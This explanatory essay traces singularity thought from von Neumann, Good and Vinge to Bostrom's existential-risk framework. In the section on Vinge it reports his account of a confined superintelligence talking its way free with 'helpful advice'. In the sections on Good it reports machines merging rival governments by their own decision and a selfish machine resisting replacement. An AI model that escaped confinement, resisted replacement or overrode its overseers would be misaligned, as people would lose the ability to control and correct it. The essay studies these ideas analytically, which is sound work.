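# Would a technological singularity be a catastrophe or only the end of existing social forms?

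## What do the terms mean, and what is in dispute?

A technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, usually driven by machine intelligence, ends human affairs as we know them. Writers have used the phrase for decades without agreeing on what would end. *John von Neumann*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memoir of the mathematician, was already ambiguous on this point. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. This, he wrote, made it look as if humanity was nearing "some essential singularity", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

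One can read this as a claim about prediction. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes as close as you like to every value. Analytic continuation, the standard way of extending a function beyond the region where it is known, cannot extend the function to such a point. On the next page of the memoir, Ulam describes von Neumann's method of political forecasting, which drew on an enormous knowledge of history, as "a sort of analytic continuation". Ulam does not connect the two ideas, but a reader who does could conclude that reasoning forward from the past stops working at the singularity.

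The sentence can also sound like a forecast of disaster, but Ulam doesn't connect it to the disaster von Neumann did forecast. In a separate passage about wars and politics, Ulam writes that after the Second World War von Neumann thought another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, and notes that he was wrong.

The sentence may instead be about institutions and ways of life. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". On this reading, people would survive the end of their affairs "as we know them". This reading is closest to the wording, but a one-sentence paraphrase is weak evidence of what von Neumann believed, and his own 1955 essay on technology is a better guide. When the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted the sentence in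 *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

### Three separate claims

To call the singularity a *rupture in prediction* is to claim that present models and concepts cannot forecast what follows it. This claim concerns what forecasters can know and leaves open whether what follows is good or bad. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that at the centre of a black hole "our ability to predict the future would break down", and observes that this metaphor from physics hides "how good something is supposed to be for you".

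The origin of life was an unforeseeable change but not a disaster. Nobody studying the sterile Earth would have had the concepts to forecast a forest or a nervous system. Yet Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, count it as probably an enormous improvement in the planet's prospects. It also disrupted no institutions, because none existed.

A *catastrophe* is a very large loss to humanity. It can be perfectly foreseeable. Astronomers might calculate years ahead the hour at which an asteroid will kill everyone. Parliaments and wages would vanish with the people, but nothing would replace them, and they might work until the last morning. A survey of definitions by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), includes a clearer example of catastrophe without institutional change. It lists extreme climate change that permanently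 and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without bringing extinction any nearer. Climate scientists could see that coming, and the smaller population could go on voting, trading and working for wages.

A *social form* is a durable way of organising life together, such as wage labour, the nation-state, private property or representative government. Every social form depends on certain circumstances. An institution is *exhausted* when it can no longer function because those circumstances have gone. An exhausted institution fails even when everybody wants to keep it, unlike an abolished one, which would have kept working if its opponents had let it.

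Britain's turnpike trusts are a modest example of a social form ending without catastrophe. The trusts maintained main roads with toll money and depended on long-distance coach traffic. Railways took that traffic, Parliament wound up the trusts over several decades, and public authorities took over the roads. Anyone could follow the change, and humanity lost very little. Social forms can also end violently. Ulam writes that the First World War "shattered the existing economic and social patterns" of von Neumann's Hungary, and that Budapest went from second capital of an empire to principal town of a small country. This was both a disaster and the end of a social form, and the two have coincided often enough in history that people confuse them.

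An event can be "unpredictable" in one respect and predictable in another. In an analogy from Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. No one can predict when the bomb will go off or what legislators will do about it, but anyone can predict that the result will be devastating and that anguished public argument will follow. So a claim that the singularity makes prediction impossible is incomplete unless it specifies what can't be predicted: the date, the size of the change, who gains from it, or what people do next.

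### When is a catastrophe existential?

In its classical sense, "catastrophe" meant a sudden turn, for better or worse. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recall this when they borrow J. R. R. Tolkien's word *eucatastrophe*, a sudden turn for the good. Any singularity would be a catastrophe in the classical sense, so there would be no dispute. The modern sense requires a loss, and the literature on AI and other extreme risks mostly concerns one kind of loss, called existential.

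The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An existential risk, according to Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, threatens to bring an early end to the intelligent life that arose on Earth, or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He sorts risks by scope, from one person up to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. Existential risks are crushing in severity and reach nearly all future generations. He then divides them into four classes:

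- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the highest productivity and control over nature that it could feasibly achieve)
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives and never gets there
- flawed realisation, in which it gets there in a way that is dismal and beyond repair
- subsequent ruination, in which it gets there in good order and later loses everything

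Only one of the four is extinction, but Bostrom groups them because he thinks most of the loss lies in the future they would close off. He cites a thought experiment by Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the larger difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was very much worse, because it also removes all the history still to come. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, that makes 10^18 years of life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. On that estimate, the immediate deaths are a small part of the loss, and anything else that closed off the same future would be about as bad.

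Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord defines the idea more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*). In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) explains that losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. These could be a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation permanently stuck in a terrible form.

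This is why a permanent loss of control can count as existential even if it kills nobody. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. They place the catastrophe at the takeover rather than the eruption, because from then on it was only a matter of time before something wiped out humanity.

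They then consider a case in which a slight chance of escape remains. Bostrom's definition handles this awkwardly, because if people do escape, the loss was never permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that the future of a free humanity is worth 100, that life under the regime is worth nothing, and that the chance of escape is 2 per cent. The takeover is an existential catastrophe because it cuts expected value from 100 to 2. If the chance of escape later disappears, expected value drops from 2 to 0, which is another existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, expected value rises from 2 back to 100, which is an existential eucatastrophe.

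Ord applies the same thinking to machines in *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book published in the magazine Nautilus. He writes that humanity can choose its future, while chimpanzees and blackbirds cannot, because humans have superior mental abilities. An artificial intelligence that surpassed humans in almost every domain could leave them in the position of chimpanzees today, alive but with no say in their future.

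On these definitions, a loss of control is an existential catastrophe when what follows is far worse than what people could otherwise have reached, so not every handover of control is one. Greaves argues that the replacement of *Homo sapiens* as the dominant species, even by artificial intelligence, need not be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Bostrom says that if humans changed themselves into a different species this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and that permanently ruling out such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. But he also gives a reason to be wary of losing control. People may not yet know which outcomes are best, so the ability to notice and correct mistakes is very valuable, and a permanent loss of control removes it.

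The existential standard is very high, and some critics object to it. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, argues that Bostrom's scheme demotes historical mass violence, including genocide, to a lesser category. The objection has some merit as a warning about vocabulary, because a singularity that killed a tenth of humanity and left the survivors free to rebuild would not count as "existential" but would still be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

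### Three schools, and what each one claims

The best-known attempt to sort out the meanings of "singularity" is a short essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought and attributed to each a modest core claim and a much stronger claim.

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so people who expect the next decades to resemble the last ones will underestimate how much will change. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. This is the opposite of claiming that prediction breaks down. The school implies a great deal of social change, but neither claim is about a particular institution or a loss to humanity.

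*Event horizon* is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a mind smarter than their own will do. The strong claim is only about prediction, but the core claim implies some change in social forms, since a world different in kind would be unlikely to keep all its present institutions.

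*Intelligence explosion* is Yudkowsky's own school and that of the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, which can in turn raise intelligence, creating a feedback loop. The strong claim also describes the rate of improvement, which Yudkowsky compares to nuclear fission. If each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, the chain keeps growing until it meets physical limits. If the average were one half, an improvement would lead to only one more in total (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on), and the process would die out. Both claims concern only the cause and speed of the change, so someone could accept them and expect either an excellent future or a terrible one.

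Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support each other while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending today's hardware trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, contradicts both the strong event horizon claim, that such forecasts are impossible, and the strong intelligence explosion claim, that progress would leave the old curve. None of the three definitions mentions catastrophe. The closest the essay comes is a "dreaded fourth meaning", apocalyptism, which Yudkowsky lists as a misunderstanding. It is his name for the vague report that some technology enthusiasts expect something huge and quasi-religious to happen. An argument from any of the three schools that the singularity would be a disaster therefore needs premises beyond the definition.

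### Four positions

People may expect the singularity to bring catastrophe, the exhaustion of social forms, both, or neither. Those who hold the same one of these four positions may still differ in their beliefs about prediction.

Ord represents the *catastrophe* view. He is concerned mainly with humanity's long-term potential, and considers the fate of particular institutions secondary. He considers catastrophe a serious risk, though he calls the case for it "clearly speculative". Kurzweil holds the *transformation* view, in which humanity overcomes the old limits of human life and is better off. Sarosiek (2025), reviewing Kurzweil's latest book in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, faults him for neglecting the ethical and social dilemmas of so large a change. Vinge fits *both* views. He expected the end of the human era and the "throwing away of all the previous rules",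 and thought the time afterwards could be "pretty bad", with physical extinction as one possibility.

People who think no singularity will come answer *neither*. Vinge himself names the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argued against the practicality of machine minds. If Penrose is right, Vinge wrote, hardware would become very powerful and then level off, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age. Another sceptic, Mareš (2026), interprets the idea in *Technological Singularity* as a myth of digital culture that updates old religious hopes of salvation. That may well explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't refute the forecast, since a story with religious origins can still come true.

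Penrose disputes whether the event will happen, while the other positions differ mainly on what it would do. The philosopher Petr Jedlička fits neither group. In the abstract of his talk *Bomb, Roller Coaster, Tree, and Mistletoe?* (2025), he argues that technological progress could slow, stall or reverse, and so rule out an AI singularity, while a "social singularity" becomes more likely and does not depend on the technological one. Brand had noticed one way this could begin when he wrote in 1999 that the mere prospect of a singularity already changes behaviour. He said that people who believe the future beyond a certain date is unknowable start to treat haste as a virtue, and what they once called reckless becomes "swift and decisive action".

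## What did the first writers expect to happen to society?

Ulam's sentence does not make clear what von Neumann thought would end, but von Neumann had written on the subject himself three years earlier. In *Can we survive technology?*, an article for Fortune magazine, von Neumann (1955) argued that the world was entering a crisis because technology had outgrown the planet and the political units that divide it. He was then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, and one of his computers had played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb, so he had first-hand knowledge of the technology that worried him most.

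### An earth too small for its technology

The industrial revolution, as von Neumann described it, gave people cheaper energy, easier control and faster communication, and progress in any one of these made the other two more effective. People could do large things faster. But human reaction times and habits hardly change, so most undertakings still took about as long as before. People used the extra speed to operate over larger areas, and firms, markets and states grew to match. For example, a merchant whose letters travelled twice as fast traded with places twice as far away, rather than finishing a year's business in six months.

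That kind of growth needs room. From the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, there was always more territory to open up and more of the world to integrate politically, and von Neumann thought this had absorbed the tensions that technology created. He called this room for expansion a safety factor, but the size of the earth limited it, and by 1955 he believed the limit was very close.

His evidence was mostly military. A large territory gives its defenders time to retreat, regroup and work out a response. By 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to fight a modern war, and only Russia could suffer a major defeat without collapsing. Better aircraft would soon have made Russia too small as well, even without nuclear weapons. He expected existing nations to become as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the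 weapons of 1900. He feared that with nuclear weapons, even a minor invention could decide a war before the other side had devised a countermeasure.

In this argument, the state is a social form that no longer works. States exist largely to protect the people inside their borders, and they can do so only if an attacker needs a long time to cross their territory. Once attackers can cross it quickly, the state cannot protect its citizens, however loyal they are. Von Neumann wrote that the new technology was in "total conflict" with political units that were "momentarily still valid". This failure endangers human survival because states that can no longer defend themselves can still destroy one another. He observed that in any recent century such a situation would have led to war.

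Nuclear weapons were only the most urgent case. Von Neumann expected energy to become free within a few decades, like "unmetered air", and people to control the climate. They could melt an ice field, for example, by spreading a microscopic layer of coloured matter over it so that it absorbed more sunlight. He thought this would cost roughly as much as building a railway system. Measures in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate countries, and a parliament that governs one territory has no way to settle whose rainfall should change. Such projects would therefore tie every nation's affairs to every other's more thoroughly than the threat of war had.

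Von Neumann called a ban on dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution". He argued that the sciences are so intertwined that banning one technology would, in the long run, require ending all technological progress. Useful techniques are also hard to separate from harmful ones. Governments had tried to keep military science apart from open science, but their secrets lasted perhaps five years, and a ban would have to be permanent. Any country that broke the ban would gain an advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. But a world authority strong enough to do that could exist only if nations had already resolved their quarrels, so the ban would not be what saved them. Finally, he thought that a civilisation so committed to invention would accept such a restraint only if the disasters it feared had already happened.

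He overstated the case somewhat. Since 1987, governments almost everywhere have phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, without a world government. But those chemicals had substitutes and little military value, so a country gained little by cheating. His argument is stronger for technologies that win wars.

He preferred the abolition of war, but doubted that revulsion against it would outlast the memory of the last one. The remaining options were "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" and, once climate control arrived, new political forms and procedures. He declined to say what these would be, writing that even smaller technological changes had transformed political and social relationships and that most contemporary first guesses about the results had been wrong. All three claims that later writers attach to the singularity appear in the article as a sequence: technology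 undermines a political form, the failure of that form endangers humanity, and nobody can predict what will replace it. His most hopeful thought was that humanity had come through similar tests before, "after varying amounts of trouble".

Many of the article's forecasts failed. Energy is not free, nobody controls the climate, and 1980 passed without a nuclear war. Most of the states that von Neumann called militarily defenceless still exist. They have added procedures such as arms-control treaties and inspections, but mainly they have gone on taxing, legislating and running schools, which they can do without being able to stop a missile. An institution can apparently lose the ability to do one central job and continue with the rest for decades, which makes exhaustion slower and less visible than his word "crisis" suggests.

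The article covers automation but not machines that think. In a short piece on atomic defence from the same period, von Neumann estimated that the capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945, a thousandfold increase in a decade. He drew no conclusion from this about whether machines would take over the thinking. Yet his argument depended on human reaction times, which had kept the pace of most undertakings fixed while their scale grew. A machine that could do the thinking would remove that limit, and undertakings would then move faster as well as cover a wider area.

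### Good's machines and the problems they would cause

I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the war, and the two talked then about intelligent machines. Good first published his expectations in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. The result would be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

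In that passage, Good predicted the end of work before he described the two possible outcomes, so work would end even in utopia. He took it as given that a social form on which nearly everyone relied would disappear, and left open only whether people would survive. In his account, people could influence the outcome only by setting the machines' aim beforehand, and the rest would depend on the machines.

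In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good supposed that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought many times the money would probably be enough to build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would be enough to match the baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. After that, he expected medicine and other sciences to leap ahead from month to month and human scientists perhaps to be reduced to a minor role.

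I. J. Good expected two social problems. Medicine would eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation, and the main machines would design efficient low-grade robots that would put people out of work. The robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably sit inside the main machines. Good thought the machines would need to make political and economic suggestions to compensate for the problems their existence had created. He added, not very seriously, that people would follow sensible suggestions if they came out of impressive-looking boxes.

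Others also worried about unemployment. In the same volume as Good's chapter, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge proposed that being unemployed was harder than most jobs and should pay accordingly. If the pay were high enough, he wrote, people would willingly give up half of it to have a job. Selfridge was joking, but he did suggest a replacement for wage labour as a way of distributing income, whereas Good left the machines to design one.

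Good's other proposal was that there should sooner or later be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could meet at a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would presumably decide to connect themselves into one. He called this a possible route to world government and added, "Oracles of the world unite!"

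This would be a new political form of the kind von Neumann had said was necessary. It also seems to avoid his objection that a world authority can exist only after nations have settled their differences, because the machines would settle those differences themselves. But if two machines can decide on their own to merge their owners' rival governments, the United Nations does not control them in any ordinary sense. Good did not discuss this conflict between his solution to international rivalry, which requires the machines to act independently, and his safeguard, which requires them to obey.

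He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that he might be wrong and that machines might be merely "fantastically useful", able to translate languages and to write uninspired music and poetry at great speed. He thought even those machines would transform scientific research and trading methods. So he expected some social change even without an intelligence explosion, although he considered it "odds on" that machine intelligence was not limited to that level.

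### The argument of 1965, premise by premise

The best-known version came next, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and human intelligence would be "left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

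People often quote the passage without its final condition, as James Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Barrat is a documentary film-maker, and the piece is an extract from his book on the dangers of AI. Omitting the condition makes Good seem to promise that machines will look after everything, when he made that promise depend on the machine's behaviour. Barrat also points out that the condition is odd, since Good expected people to learn from the machine itself how to control it.

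In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument and filled a gap in it. Good says that the machine could design better machines than people can. It does not immediately follow that it could design a machine better than itself, which is what an explosion requires. Chalmers supplied the missing step by noticing that people designed the first machine, so it falls within the range of what people can design. In outline, the argument then goes like this:

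1. People will design a machine more intelligent than any human.
2. The more intelligent a designer is, the more intelligent is the best machine that it can design.
3. So the first such machine can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design.
4. People designed the first machine, so this successor is more intelligent than the first.
5. By the same reasoning, each successor can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
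6. Each machine does what it is capable of doing.
7. So there will be a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

Good's argument is entirely about machines and their design. It does not establish that the sequence goes very far, because each improvement could be smaller than the last, an objection that belongs to the debates about take-off. The argument also assumes that each machine will design a better one if it can. Good saw a difficulty with this assumption in his 1962 chapter, where he remarked that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

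In the argument for an intelligence explosion, society appears as something that might stop the explosion. Chalmers qualified his version with "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create more intelligent ones. A disaster could do this, as could people who did not want to continue or who actively prevented it. Anyone who expects the explosion must therefore believe that people will not stop it. Von Neumann's case against bans is one reason to believe this, though it is an argument about politics rather than intelligence.

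To get from the sequence of machines to the end of a social form, one needs at least two more premises:

8. Machines will take over work that people now do, in the economy, in research or in government.
9. The social form in question depends on people doing that work.

A conclusion about catastrophe needs different ones:

10. The machines, or the people who direct them, will have aims that are very bad for humanity.
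11. Nobody will be able to stop or correct them in time.

If machines take over the work but do not have bad aims, wage labour ends and people are fine. A machine with bad aims could kill everyone without ever taking anyone's job. Good's remarks concern separate assumptions, none of which follows from the explosion. His 1962 remark about unemployment assumes that machines take over the work, his 1959 advice to give them the aim of serving human beings is meant to ensure that their aims are good, and the docility condition concerns whether people can stay in control.

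In 1965 Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way". He thought such machines would create social problems but might also be able to solve them, along with the problems that "microbes and men" had created. He expected people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even love them. He also had an economic reason for thinking that they would soon exceed human ability. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people could make human brains by the usual method. Good replied, in a remark that Barrat quotes, that if someone could build such a machine, then at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent.

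The opening sentence about survival depends on yet another premise, that something else threatens humanity and the machine would remove the threat. Barrat thinks Good had in mind the nuclear arms race, war, pollution and similar problems, which only better thinking could solve. The dates fit this view. In a note quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, Good traced the paper to talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and in January 1963. On this reading, building the machine early improves humanity's chances only if the machine is less likely to destroy people than the dangers it would remove. The explosion argument provides no information about either probability.

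### From survival to extinction

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had not yet arrived, and repeated that he expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He suggested that people start an association to deal with the dangers, and mentioned a scheme for "press-button peace" based on computerised cooperation between countries. The association is the more modest idea and, unlike the United Nations machine, does not require the thing it is meant to guard against.

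By the end of the century Good had become much gloomier. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote playfully in the third person. In it he recalled his sentence about the survival of man, which he said he wrote "during the Cold War", and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought people could not prevent the machines from taking over because of international competition, and wrote of himself, "He thinks we are lemmings." His former assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy of the biography to Barrat, who quotes it.

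This is a few lines in an unpublished and rather jokey document, and the word "suspects" makes it less than a firm forecast. Barrat, who had counted Good among the optimists, presents it as a surprising change of heart. But Good had named extermination as a possible outcome as early as 1959, so he had only changed his mind about how likely it was. The reason he gives is a changed view of how governments behave, which required no change in his premises about machine design. In 1962 he had expected international rivalry to disappear when the American and Russian machines joined together, but in 1998 he expected it to stop anyone from holding back.

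### Vinge's post-human era

Between Good's papers and Vinge's essay, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). Much of the paper concerns timing, although its subtitle refers to social effects. Solomonoff described a series of milestones ending in machines with capacities well beyond a single person's, and argued that machines that sped up machine design would bring progress to a limit point soon afterwards. His discussion of society was fairly practical, with suggestions for making good use of the extremely rapid growth he expected.

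Vinge was much less comfortable with the prospect. He thought that Good's 1965 paper captured the essence of the runaway but left out its most disturbing consequences. (Good's 1959 report does mention extermination, but Vinge does not cite it.) Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He argued that progress would speed up because the machines could run through possibilities far faster than people can, just as people who imagine the consequences of an action solve problems far faster than natural selection does. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

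Vernor Vinge expected society to notice the singularity approaching. Automation would replace people in increasingly high-level jobs, and truly productive work would be left to "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". The old predictions of technological unemployment would come true. This forecast concerns wage labour before the singularity, and it could be right even if the singularity never happens.

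Like von Neumann, Vinge thought that prohibition would fail. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage, whether economic, military or even artistic, that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He did not think that people could confine the machine either. He asks the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with limited access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one hour for the masters is about 114 years for the prisoner. He had little doubt that, over years of its own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He also thought that building rules into the machine's mind would not help, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous machines without them.

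The thought experiment is persuasive about speed, but it assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, as does most of the case against confinement. A machine with no such wish would pose a different problem. Vinge imagined one, a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, and called the idea a wonderful dream. He doubted that people would get it, again because of competition.

Vinge thought human extinction was possible. He recalled a remark by Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, that governments with that technology might simply decide they no longer needed citizens. But Vinge thought extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and suggested thinking about the different ways people treat animals. Minds of roughly human ability would still be useful as components of larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very human-like, but so single-mindedly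 dedicated to their task that today they would be in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, though they might be the closest thing to humans that remained. In the terms of the existential-risk literature, this would be a permanent loss of humanity's prospects in a world still full of minds.

People who kept their old bodies and brains could at best hope for kind treatment. Vinge attributed to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule" that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, though he could not find where Good had written it. Vinge liked the rule but admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

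He did look for a gentler way to get there. People could improve their own minds instead of building a separate one, an approach he called intelligence amplification. Some of his suggestions were modest, such as letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments, having artists work with graphics programs as partners, and making decision-support systems take guidance from their users as well as give it. Others involved connecting computers directly to the brain. He thought intelligence amplification would probably be much easier than pure AI, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems of building a mind.

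Vernor Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a clearly safer route to the singularity, but he ended up sure only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that individuals who amplified their own intelligence would become "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years in which competition was deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be more benign than an enhanced human. Vinge did not think that tools for coordinating groups would automatically make politics fairer either, because in a political meeting they would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

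So amplification would keep people involved, but some might have to fear other people instead of machines. Vinge did not think this familiar social danger made the project hopeless. He wrote that people were still the initiators and could set the initial conditions, even if it was unclear, as with an avalanche, which nudge was the right one.

In Vinge's best case, humans become their own successors, and anyone who prefers to remain unchanged is treated well, perhaps even given the appearance of being in charge. People could live as long as the universe lasts. But a mind that stayed the same size would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, so it would have to grow, and eventually it would feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Minds could also copy parts of themselves and merge with other minds. Vinge admitted that this future looked like a happy dream from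 one angle and a lot like his worst case from another. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds that communicate slowly.

He thought that much of what people value, such as knowledge and memory, need never be lost in such a world. Institutions would be harder to preserve. To take an example he doesn't give, elections require officials to count the voters, and if one person can split into two and later merge with a neighbour, there is no correct number of ballots to hand out.

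## Does unpredictability imply catastrophe?

Vinge believed that a mind cannot foresee what a much greater mind will do. If he was right, nobody can predict what will happen after the singularity. Some people infer from this that the singularity will probably be a disaster, but unpredictability alone does not make disaster likely, so the inference needs another premise.

### The opaque wall

According to Vinge (1993), science-fiction writers noticed the problem first because they had to write specific stories about what technology might do. They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead. When they began to take superhuman machines seriously, they felt "an opaque wall across the future" that was uncomfortably close. Even an empire confined to the solar system now seemed to belong to minds that no human author could portray.

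Vinge told Kelly (1995), in the magazine interview *Singular Visionary*, that he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". His usual comparison was with goldfish. In a 2008 interview with Orban (*Remembering Vernor Vinge*), he said that a goldfish could not understand what he and Orban were doing that afternoon.

The comparison depends on the greater mind being different in kind, not just faster. Vinge called a human-like mind that runs very fast "weakly superhuman". People could follow its reasoning if they had enough time. To show that a strongly superhuman mind would be more than fast, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. If people are to the machine as the dog is to people, extra time will not help them understand it.

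*Event Horizon Thesis*, by the user steven0461 on the forum LessWrong, gives a short argument for Vinge's view. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you could do the same things yourself, so you would be a superintelligence too. You are not one, so you cannot always predict it. The argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting everything a superintelligence would do. Similarly, a patient without a doctor's skill can't predict every diagnosis but can still predict that the doctor won't prescribe arsenic.

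### The 1998 symposium

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them before an open email discussion. Unlike the audiences Vinge was used to, these critics mostly accepted that machines could think. They more often doubted that the results would be unknowable.

Nick Bostrom complained that people were using "singularity" for three different things. *Verticality* is extremely fast technological progress, *superintelligence* is the arrival of greater-than-human minds, and *unpredictability* is the impossibility of knowing what follows. He asked whether, if the first two happened and somebody had correctly forecast the results, people should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom thought this question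 was purely verbal but worth settling to avoid misunderstandings.

His more serious objection was to the strict form of unpredictability, the claim that nothing can be known about the world after the singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, because they could not predict the effects of their actions. This is a problem for Vinge, who had written that people can still set the initial conditions. That advice makes sense only if people can predict something about which conditions lead to better results.

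Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour. He also suggested that the world would end up on one of a fairly small number of "tracks", each leading to the state that best satisfied some set of values. To predict the track, a forecaster would ask what values the people who built the first superintelligence were likely to have. Bostrom accepted that the forecaster might get the track right and still have no idea what it would feel like to live there.

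Hanson attacked the goldfish comparison. He argued that goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have a general ability to reason and use language, and already know a good deal about minds in general. People had learned much about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and groups manage systems that no member understands alone. He thought the view ahead "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than ending at a wall. I see no contradiction between this and Vinge's difficulty as a novelist, because much of Hanson's argument concerns what people could grasp if somebody explained it to them, and an explanation that comes after the event cannot help them forecast it.

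When the argument continued on the Extropians email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people fairly well in the respects that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans with nets, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. By analogy, people should be able to predict some simple things about superhuman minds. The example also shows where such predictions fail, because avoiding large animals does not protect butterflies from insecticides or ploughed meadows, which can kill far more of them than nets do.

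Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, argued that predicting the future does not require certainty, only grounds for thinking some outcomes more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Clinton would beat Dole, but it was reasonable to think he very probably would. Nielsen also thought people could rule some futures out. Relativity makes it very unlikely that any machine will send signals faster than light. In 1982 physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Computer scientists have proved that some problems take impractically long to solve, however clever the programmer. But Nielsen admitted that such limits were arguably not the interesting ones. He was not sure whether people could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since forecasting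 them is hard enough in the present world.

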